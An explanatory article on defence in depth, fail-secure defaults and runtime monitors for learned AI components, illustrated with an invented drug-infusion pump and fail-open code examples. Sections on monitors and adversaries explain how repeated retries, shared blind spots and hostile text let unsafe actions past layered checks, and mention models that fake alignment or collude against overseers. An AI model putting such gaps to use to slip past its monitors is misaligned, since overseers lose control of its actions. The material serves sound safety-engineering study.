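# Defence in depth, fail-secure defaults and continuous invariant checking in safety-critical AI software

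## What the terms mean and where the ideas come from

Safety-critical software is software whose errors can injure people or do lasting damage. It runs reactors, aircraft, railway signals and medical devices. Its engineers have long assumed that any single part of it may fail, so they surround each dangerous function with several layers. A layer is one protection that can by itself prevent, detect or limit a harm. This arrangement is called defence in depth, and under it harm requires more than one layer to fail. Most of the methods are older than modern AI. AI adds a component that learned its behaviour from data, and nobody can fully specify or verify that behaviour in advance.

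An invented hospital pump gives one patient a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. Every minute, or 1,440 times a day, a learned model reads the patient's measurements and proposes a new infusion rate. A separate program checks each proposal and determines whether the pump accepts it. This program is a runtime monitor, which is software that watches a running system and reports or blocks violations of stated rules. Too much or too little of the drug is dangerous. The example also assumes that stopping the drug suddenly is dangerous because the patient's blood pressure may collapse, so switching the pump off is not a safe response to a problem. All numbers in the example are illustrative.

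### Why the protection sits outside the model

If a programmer had written the dosing rule by hand, a reviewer could compare the code with its specification line by line. A learned model can't be checked this way, because training produces its behaviour from examples, and nobody can tell from its parameters what dose it will propose for a patient unlike any in the training data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for learned components in physical machines, lists perception errors, an incomplete view of the situation, randomness in the model's output, and distribution shift, where conditions in use drift away from those in training. Any of these can undermine the assumptions behind a safety argument before the system visibly breaks a rule. For instance, a partly blocked pressure line could make the patient's pressure look low,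 and the model might then raise the dose in steps that each look reasonable.

Developers also retrain and replace models faster than anyone can recertify a whole system, as Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They propose attaching the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) to the monitor rather than the model. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) takes the same position on AI that controls networks. It argues that full predictability may be unrealistic to demand of a highly adaptive model, so a dedicated layer should check the model's actions instead.

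Wan and colleagues prove when this separation holds. The model must have no route to the pump except through the monitor. The designers must have certified a fallback that takes over whenever the monitor refuses, with a residual risk of at most η that the certificate is wrong. And at each step t the whole set of actions that the monitor would permit must contain no unsafe one, except with probability at most α_t. Then, over T steps,

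P(at least one violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

whichever model stands behind the monitor, even a hostile one, and even if someone swaps it halfway through. With 1,440 proposals a day and α_t at one in a million, the sum comes to 0.00144. That limits the pump to about one bad day in 700, before adding η.

The words "whole set" matter, because many monitors test one proposal at a time. Suppose a monitor wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals, and the model may try again after each refusal. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that some unsafe proposal gets through in k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 0.40 after ten attempts and 0.92 after fifty. The model needs no ill intent for this; retrying is enough. (If the mistakes coincide perfectly, retrying adds nothing.)

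Monitors also can't distinguish between situations that produce identical data. In the example of the blocked pressure line, raising the rate is right if the patient's pressure has fallen but dangerous if the line has clogged. If the monitor's data are exactly the same in both cases, a monitor that permits the dangerous increase at most 1% of the time can permit the needed increase at most 1% of the time. Better sensors can help distinguish the two cases, which stricter rules can't do.

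Regulators also tend to favour outside checks. According to *GURU* (2026), which describes a system for automating engineering work, aviation guidance in Europe and the United States places learned components inside a development process with independent verification, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. There is less agreement on how strict the outside checks should be. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work on language-model agents, says that zero violations are hard to guarantee in open-ended systems. It suggests hard blocking for severe and clear-cut violations, and probability-based warnings for the rest. It rates the evidence for one such warning system as very low because researchers had tested it only on automated driving and household agents.

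### Five levels around a reactor

Defence in depth entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*. The early version generally had three levels: cautious design, control of abnormal operation, and safety systems for accidents that the designers had foreseen. Then a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Engineers added measures for managing accidents beyond the foreseen ones, and planning for the population outside the fence. The standard account is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which an advisory group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It gives each level an objective and a means:

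| Level | Objective | Essential means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control accidents that the design allows for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions: halt the accident's progress and limit its consequences | Complementary measures; accident management |
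| 5 | Limit radiological harm after a significant release | Off-site emergency response |

Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. The infusion pump has rough counterparts: careful training and testing of the model at level 1, the runtime monitor at level 2, a simple backup dosing program at level 3, an automatic switch to a restricted state at level 4, and the hospital's emergency team at level 5.

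The IAEA group put prevention first because a plant's performance generally deteriorates once it leaves familiar conditions, and measures taken then are less predictable. The group also said that the presence of other levels does not justify running the plant with one missing. Having several independent levels also makes reliability easier to confirm, because each component needs only moderate reliability and engineers can observe a moderate failure rate in ordinary experience. With few levels, a component must be so reliable that the data to confirm it hardly exist. The group counted software reliability among the things that probability calculations handle badly.

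Defence in depth depends on the levels being independent. A fire or a flood can start an accident and disable the response to it at the same moment. Engineers call the failure of several levels for one shared reason a common-cause failure, and it can leave five levels giving little more protection than one. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) keeps the five levels but records two conventions for the boundary between levels 3 and 4, which differ on where to put the measures that prevent a core from melting in an accident worse than the design basis. It calls for the levels to be as independent as is reasonably practicable, particularly levels 3 and 4. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), on small modular reactors, finds that the concept is still valid after more than 25 years but that its implementation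 needs strengthening, and it lists independence first among the areas to strengthen.

The best-known image of defence in depth comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), in which the psychologist James Reason compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm gets through when holes in many slices briefly line up, nearly always because someone's slip combines with a weakness that designers or managers left in the system earlier.

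### Four principles from computer security

Computer security researchers developed related advice for dealing with intruders rather than equipment failures. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and a university course still used their original pages four decades later (Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). They offered principles because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. A secure system must prevent every unauthorised act, and ordinary use does not reveal whether it meets this negative requirement. Learned models pose the same difficulty, since no run of sensible doses from a model proves that it will never produce a wildly wrong one. Four of the eight principles matter most here.

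*Fail-safe defaults* means basing access on permission rather than exclusion, a rule that Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this rule, now called default-deny, a system refuses every action that has not been explicitly permitted. The rule makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer leaves an action off the list of permitted ones, the system refuses something legitimate and a user soon complains. With a list of forbidden actions, a missing entry means the system allows something harmful, and perhaps nobody notices. The pump's monitor should hold a description of acceptable rates and refuse any rate outside it.

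*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers easily overlook. Any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check needs scrutiny, because the authority behind that result may have changed. For the pump, a service port that sets the rate directly would break the principle, however good the monitor on the main route. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. It states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the check, so the check must be combined with isolation that blocks other routes.

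In 1972, James Anderson set out three criteria for a "reference monitor", a checking mechanism: nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these criteria to rules placed in a model's input. Such rules fail all three, because only the model's own behaviour enforces them. Only a defence outside the model can pass, but it protects only the route it covers. If the monitor is itself a language model, it can also be misled by the text of the action it judges, because it has to read that text.

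*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protection mechanism small and simple. Ordinary use does not expose security flaws, so someone must inspect the mechanism line by line, and people can do that only if it is small. This is much of the reason for putting a short program in charge of a large model.

*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys instead of one. R. Needham pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. If two people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons work this way. A hospital might require a doctor and a pharmacist to agree before anyone raises the pump's maximum rate.

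None of the four principles supplies the right rules. If somebody enters an adult's maximum rate for a child, a monitor that enforces that limit perfectly will still allow dangerous doses. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that checking a step against a specification does not make the specification legitimate or establish that its assumptions about the surroundings are true. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which presents a theory of monitors that block, rewrite or escalate an agent's actions, similarly uses "certified" only to mean that a guarantee holds relative to fixed definitions of what counts as a violation, or under stated statistical assumptions.

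### A door in a fire

*Fail-safe* and *fail-secure* describe different ways a system can behave when part of it breaks. If a fire cuts the power to an electronic door lock, a fail-safe lock opens, which protects people but leaves the property open to theft. A fail-secure lock stays shut, which protects the property but may keep out a rescuer. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the same trade-off. In its entry for *fail safe*, a failing system avoids damage to life and property but may compromise security; in its entry for *fail secure*, the system stays secure but may cause damage.

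A *fail-open* system lets access or action continue when a check fails or cannot run, as when a badge reader loses its list of staff and admits everybody. A *fail-closed* system, also called fail-secure, refuses access or action in that situation. A *fail-operational* system keeps working despite a fault. For example, a lock with a backup battery still reads badges and admits the right people when the main power fails.

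Failing open is also failing safe for the door, but not for the pump, where a monitor that failed open would allow any rate the model proposed. The 1975 term "fail-safe defaults" adds to the confusion because it describes defaults that refuse access, which would now be called fail-secure.

Fail-safe design began with railway signals in the late nineteenth century, according to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* page. A broken wire or a failed relay made the signal show "stop". This works because a stationary train is usually in a safe state, meaning a condition the system can enter and hold for a stated time without unacceptable harm. Some systems, such as the infusion pump, are not in a safe state when they are off.

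Designers of real doors often avoid the choice by treating entry and exit differently. The US National Institutes of Health's building guidance, *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), applies both terms only to the outside of the door. It recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, including those of laboratories with dangerous organisms, but people inside must still be able to get out. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and customers may use only in an emergency. The pump needs a similar split. When a check cannot run, the monitor should refuse the model's new proposal while the pump keeps delivering the drug at a rate that doctors consider safe for the time being. Refusal can also cause problems, such as an outage if the monitor refuses everything.

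### The parts around the model

How much protection the pump's layers give together depends on how often a single cause defeats several of them. For example, the model and the monitor may both go wrong if they read the same faulty pressure sensor. The pump also has two defaults. Default-deny applies to proposals that nobody has permitted, and fail-secure applies to checks that crash or time out.

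The monitor's rules are invariants, conditions that must hold at every moment of operation, such as an upper limit on the infusion rate or on how much it may change in a minute. When the learned model can no longer be trusted, a fallback controller takes over, which is a simple, verified program that keeps delivering the drug by a fixed rule. An anomaly detector is software meant to detect problems that break none of the written rules, by scoring how far behaviour departs from normal. Its errors are misses, where a dangerous event goes undetected, and false alarms, where a harmless event is treated as dangerous.

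If the problem is serious enough, the system goes into lockdown, an automatic change to a restricted or stopped state that lasts until an authorised person releases it. For this patient, the system must keep delivering some of the drug in the restricted state. The software passes other decisions to a nurse or doctor by escalation, which sets a deadline for an answer and a default if nobody responds. Finally, the hospital has to test the whole arrangement, including what happens when parts fail together, and base its safety case on the results.

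## How much protection layers add when their failures are shared

If three layers fail independently and each misses 10% of dangerous events, together they miss 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%. For the infusion pump, the layers might be the runtime monitor, an anomaly detector and a nurse who watches the display. Out of 1,000 dangerous proposals from the model, the monitor would pass 100, the detector would pass ten of those, and the nurse would overlook one.

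The benefit of stacking mediocre layers depends on how independent their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the product rule gives a one in ten billion chance that they all fail together. If their failures coincide perfectly, that chance is 10%, ten times the failure rate of the single technique.

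Real layers fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that strike every layer at once, and the rest are independent. If each layer misses a fraction q of dangerous events, n layers together miss about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With three layers, q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%, roughly ten times the 0.1% given by the product rule. A blocked pressure line that misleads the monitor, the detector and the nurse's display would be among the tenth of failures that the layers share. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would only lower the figure to 1.01%, because no number of layers can bring it below βq, which is 1%. Halving β instead would lower it to 0.59%. Once a system has a few layers, removing a shared cause usually helps more than adding another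 layer.

The model does not specify what determines β. A blocked line is an obvious shared cause, but layers can fail together even when they share no sensors, wiring or code.

### Why separately built programs fail together

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs. Supporters hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that working separately is not enough to ensure this.

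Imagine all the programs that teams might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. Now pick two programs at random. On a given input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system meets in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product rule. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

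Suppose θ is 0.91 on a tenth of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. An average program then fails on 10% of inputs, and the product rule predicts that two will fail together on 1%. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01², or 8.3%. When the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second program will probably fail on it too, even though the teams worked independently.

Correlated failures can greatly increase the number of programs needed, even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Getting below one failure in a billion by majority vote would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen because their failures are correlated.

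When programs vote, adding more of them makes the wrong answer more likely to win on any input where more than half of all possible programs fail. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the vote is most reliable with seven programs and gets worse with more. With the figures above, a two-out-of-three vote fails on 9.8% of inputs, hardly better than one program alone. Unlike adding a voter, adding a layer that can veto an action can't raise the miss rate, but it may block more harmless doses.

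Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave a more hopeful answer. Instead of letting differences arise by chance, a manager can force them, for instance by making teams use different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

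Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. If the tenth of inputs that is hard for method A is a different tenth from the one that is hard for method B, both programs fail on only 0.19% of inputs, about a fifth of the rate expected if they failed independently. Littlewood extended the result to hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that no real project can currently justify assuming a negative covariance, so that bonus should not be counted on. They do think it reasonable to expect forced diversity to improve on the Eckhardt–Lee figure, provided the individual programs are equally reliable. If the second method produces much less reliable programs than the first, the pair can be less reliable than two programs built with the first method.

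### Twenty-seven programs and a dispute

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of independence. They had students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

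Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university doesn't explain them.

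Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming process was casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available, and that the critics' rival study had never tested for independence. A later NASA experiment is stronger evidence than either point. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics favoured. The analysis, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

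Part of the objection remains unanswered. A stricter process might still reduce the overlap, but no controlled experiment had tested this at the time of the reply. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one small program they had studied.

Diversity still improved reliability. On average, three-program systems failed on about 0.004% of tests, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Littlewood and colleagues note that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a designer still has to measure the reliability of the particular combination being used.

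### Errors that language models share

Language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again. Developers also use the models as protection layers, by having one model check another's work or by having several vote.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with more answer options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models,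 even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. If that pattern continues, replacing two models with better ones will produce fewer errors, but the two models will share a larger proportion of them.

A model judging another model's answer marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same family. They also underrated more accurate models, since a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. For the pump, overrating would let a dangerous dose through, and underrating would block a needed one.

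Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

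independent votes. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Even when they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

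If two checks each miss a fraction p of dangerous events, and their misses have correlation φ, then both miss a fraction p² + φp(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and the same correlation as above, φ = 0.39, that is 4.5%, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. The second check is still useful, but it catches just over half of what the first one missed instead of nine-tenths.

Kohli's results are an imperfect guide to drug doses, because many of the items were sentences on which people disagree, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. But human disagreement explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in the main analysis, or about 14% with a finer breakdown. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, an input can be hard for language models in general without being hard for people, so a designer who judges difficulty by intuition will miss such inputs.

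*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal test. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting does not identify which one.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, report much better results from a more carefully designed panel. Their system has several models review an AI agent's proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. It selects reviewers from different model families, gives them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and lets each read only the data for its role. In some roles, a confident rejection is a veto. In He and Yu's own test of 500 scenarios, a single reviewing model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes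 and the panel approved 0.3%.

The two findings are compatible. Kohli's judges all answered the same question from the same text and decided by majority vote, whereas He and Yu's reviewers look for different problems and some can block a change alone. The 0.3% figure is probably optimistic because it leaves out ambiguous scenarios, where shared errors are most likely.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

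Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, which are methods of training or adjusting a model so that it does what people intend. They took seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged each of the 49 combinations by argument. The conditions are:

- *cost*: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, often in lost performance;
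- *capability*: models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps;
- *deception*: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- *collusion*: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them;
- *spillover*: training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general (researchers call this emergent misalignment);
- *checking*: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
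- *generalisation*: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, spillover, checking, generalisation |
| AI feedback | A model rates outputs against written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
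| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person judges | Capability, collusion, spillover, checking, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
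| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques take few resources and fit today's training methods, but they share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three gives a developer protection closer to one layer than to three. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only generalisation clearly defeats both. If that is right, a technique that is weaker on its own can be the better addition. In the earlier example, adding a second check that misses 10% but shares the first one's blind spots left a joint miss rate of 4.5%. Adding one that misses 30%, independently of the first, would leave 3%.

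As Dung and Mai acknowledge, their analysis is only exploratory. They ran no experiments, and two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception won't necessarily fail at the same time. Some entries are also debatable. For example, they write in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table, which I follow above, lists it as vulnerable to neither. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards applied after training, which make up most of the pump's layers. The comparison is best read as a warning against counting each training method as a separate layer.

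### Opponents who look for the gaps

The calculations so far average over the inputs that a system meets in ordinary use. An intelligent adversary instead searches for inputs on which every layer fails, so the average correlation between the layers' failures can be a very poor guide to how well they protect against an attack.

In the earlier example, two programs fail together on 8.3% of all inputs, but on the hard tenth they fail together 83% of the time. An adversary who can recognise a hard input can defeat both programs at that higher rate. Making hard inputs rarer doesn't solve the problem. If only one input in a million were hard for both programs, it would barely affect the average, but an adversary who found it would still succeed 83% of the time. When the two programs share no hard inputs, the adversary's best choice defeats both only 0.9% of the time. Forced diversity therefore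 helps even more against an adversary than against accidents, as long as the programs really share no hard inputs.

The adversary can be the model itself. Two of Dung and Mai's conditions, deception and collusion, describe models that work against their own safeguards. He and Yu also assume that hostile text may reach their reviewing models, and the same text could mislead several of them at once.

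Defenders of layering reply that layers make an attack harder and give more time to notice it, which is true if failed attempts leave a trace. Suppose each attempt has probability s of getting through and probability d of failing and setting off an alarm that ends the attack. If attempts are independent, the chance that the adversary gets through before the alarm is s / (s + d). With d at 5%, one layer that misses 10% of attempts gives the adversary a 67% chance. Three layers that jointly miss 1.07% reduce it to 18%. If refusals set off no alarm, d is zero and an adversary who keeps trying eventually succeeds, however small s is.

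The reply fails when an adversary can practise on a copy of the system, because nobody sees the failed attempts. It also helps little when a single success does irreversible harm. In those cases the designer needs a limit that holds for the worst input, not the average one. Wan and colleagues provide a guarantee of this kind, but somebody has to certify the whole set of actions that the monitor would permit.

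### Where independence comes from

The pump's most obvious weakness is that the model and the monitor rely on the same pressure line. If the monitor also read an inflatable arm cuff, a blocked line would no longer mislead both. Aircraft likewise estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues caution that this guards against sensor failures but doesn't show that the programs that use the readings are free of common design faults. Even small differences in input can help. In one experiment they describe, researchers reran programs that had failed, using slightly altered inputs. Depending on the fault, the chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%.

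Training data can be a shared cause of failure. Suppose the model and the anomaly detector were both trained on the records of a hospital that habitually gave too much of the drug. The model would propose high doses, and the detector would classify them as normal. Training the detector on another hospital's records would remove that shared cause.

Choosing a checker model from another company is worthwhile, but the gain is modest. On the leaderboard where Kim and colleagues knew both the company and the architecture of each model, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to two models' agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. A short hand-written rule, such as a maximum dose, differs from a language model far more than another language model does.

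Using separate teams protects against each team's slips but not against a mistake in the specification they share, such as a wrong dose limit. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor. A hospital could keep its programmers in close contact and have a pharmacist outside the project work out the dose limits separately.

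Layers that share infrastructure can fail together. A monitor that runs on the same computer as the model may stop if the model crashes it. A shared power supply, network, clock, password or automatic update can disable layers that are otherwise different. In He and Yu's design, each reviewing model runs in its own isolated environment without network access, and a separate gate carries out approved changes.

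None of these measures shows how independent two layers have become. The hospital can estimate this from its own records by counting how often the second layer missed an event that the first had also missed. Until it has that data, it could adopt He and Yu's cautious default of treating models from the same family as highly, and possibly fully, correlated. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

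## What the software does when a check fails or cannot run

The miss rates so far assume that every check returns an answer. Sometimes a check crashes, takes too long or receives data it can't read, and the software must still decide what to do with the proposal. Suppose the pump's monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous proposals when it is running, but is down 1% of the time. If the pump fails open, accepting proposals while the monitor is down, it lets through 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, of dangerous proposals. That is eleven times the monitor's own miss rate, and cutting the monitor's miss rate tenfold would only bring the total down to 1.0%. If the pump fails closed, refusing proposals while the monitor is down, the total stays at about 0.1%, but the pump also refuses about 14 more of the day's 1,440 proposals, nearly all of them harmless.

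### One proposal, step by step

At 14:05 the model proposes raising the rate from 6.0 to 6.4 millilitres an hour. The monitor acts as a gate because the proposal can reach the pump's motor only through it.

1. The model sends a message containing the patient's number, the new rate and the time of the pressure reading it used.
2. The gate checks that the message has exactly the expected form, with no field missing and none left over.
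3. It looks up the doctor's order for this patient, which permits rates from 2 to 12 millilitres an hour and changes of up to 0.5 in any minute.
4. If the order covers the proposal and the reading is recent, the gate issues an approval for that one rate, valid for ten seconds.
5. The motor controller, a small separate program, changes the rate when it receives a valid approval. Without one, it keeps the present rate.

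Because the gate applies default-deny, it refuses even kinds of action that nobody thought of when writing the order.

Step 5 matters most when something breaks. If the gate crashes, a motor controller that waits for an approval carries out no proposals, much as a railway signal goes to "stop" when its wire breaks. A controller that acted unless it received a refusal would carry out every proposal, because a crashed gate can't send a refusal.

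The same arrangement works for AI agents. *Fail-closed behavior guide*, the documentation of a gateway that approves agents' tool calls, describes how the code that runs beside the agent refuses calls. If that code can't reach the gateway, or gets anything other than a normal response, it produces a "deny" itself because it cannot confirm an approval, and the tool never starts. It also produces a "deny" if nobody has registered the agent.

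### How the gate itself can fail

| What fails | The unsafe response | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The check does not answer in time | Go ahead so that the patient isn't kept waiting | Refuse the change, and ignore an approval that arrives late |
| The proposal or the check's answer is malformed | Guess what it meant, or fill the gap with a zero | Refuse the change and record the exact message |
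| The rule file is missing or unreadable | Treat the absence of rules as the absence of restrictions | Use the last valid version if it is recent enough; otherwise refuse all changes |
| The gate crashes | Connect the model directly to the motor | Keep the present rate for a limited time and raise an alarm |
| The pressure reading is out of date | Reuse it as though it were new | Refuse the change until a fresh reading arrives |

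Late answers are dangerous because the patient's condition may have changed while the check was running. If an approval expires after ten seconds, the software won't act on an old one, and nobody has to cancel it.

Malformed answers are a problem especially when the check is a language model. Asked to "allow" or "deny" a dose, the model may write "allow, provided that the line is clear". A program that searches the answer for the word "allow" would approve the dose and ignore the condition. The program should accept only one exact form of approval and treat any other answer as a refusal.

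Software can fail open when no access rules have been set. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, includes a 2026 case in an add-on for the website software Grav. Users with only basic access could read, change and delete records in any directory that had no permissions set. The add-on did not deny access by default, so this happened without any component breaking down. The listing also includes a case in which Craft CMS, another program for running websites, failed open after a fault. When Craft could not connect to its database, it behaved as if it had not been installed yet and made parts of its installer available to anonymous visitors. Someone who had opened a session before the database went down could use the installer to read passwords and secret keys.

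### The branch that catches everything else

Programmers usually handle such failures with an error branch, which runs when the ordinary code cannot finish. The safe version of the gate approves in exactly one case:

```
function decide(proposal):
    try:
        answer = check(proposal, deadline = 200 ms)
        if answer == ALLOW:
            return ALLOW
        return DENY
    catch any error:
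        log the error
        return DENY
```

The common bug looks almost the same:

```
function decide(proposal):
    try:
        answer = check(proposal, deadline = 200 ms)
        if answer == DENY:
            return DENY
    catch any error:
        log the error
    return ALLOW
```

The second version contains two mistakes. It stops a proposal only if the answer is exactly DENY, so an empty or garbled answer gets through. After an error, it writes a line in the log and continues to the last instruction, which approves the proposal. Both versions behave identically as long as the check works, so a tester has to make the check fail on purpose to tell them apart.

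A test may itself require the unsafe behaviour. *Fail-Closed*, a post about the AI agent gptme, describes a permission check that approved a tool call whenever the check raised an error. The project already had a test for this situation, and its name ended in "exception_auto_allows", so somebody had considered the case and chosen to allow the call. The fix denied the call instead and changed the ending to "exception_denies". This made gptme fail-secure but not default-deny, because the fix applies only where the user has configured a permission system. Without one, gptme still runs tool calls as before, so that existing installations keep working.

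OpenClaw, another AI agent platform, had a related bug in its plugin installer, according to GCVE's listing. The installer scanned each plugin for security problems but installed it anyway if the scan itself failed. The maintainers fixed this at the end of March 2026 and rated it low in severity, because an operator had to choose an untrusted plugin first and could see that the scan had failed. In another bug, fixed in version 2026.5.6, OpenClaw could skip its rules for direct messages when a chat message arrived without a label for its channel type.

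Even with a catch-all branch, the software should handle foreseeable errors separately, because they may need different responses. A timeout may be worth retrying, while a corrupt rule file needs a person to fix it. If the catch-all branch handles both, the gate stays safe but nobody learns why it keeps refusing proposals.

### CWE-636 and the OWASP category

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw kept by the American research organisation MITRE, lists failing open as *CWE-636*. The entry defines it as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options. The flaw usually arises because designers want the product to "fail functional", which keeps it working and reduces support costs. In MITRE's main example, a network switch uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the intended machine. An attacker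 floods the table with false entries until it overflows, and the switch starts sending every message to every machine, including the attacker's. MITRE suggests limiting the number of entries for each connection, so that a flood disrupts only the connection it comes from.

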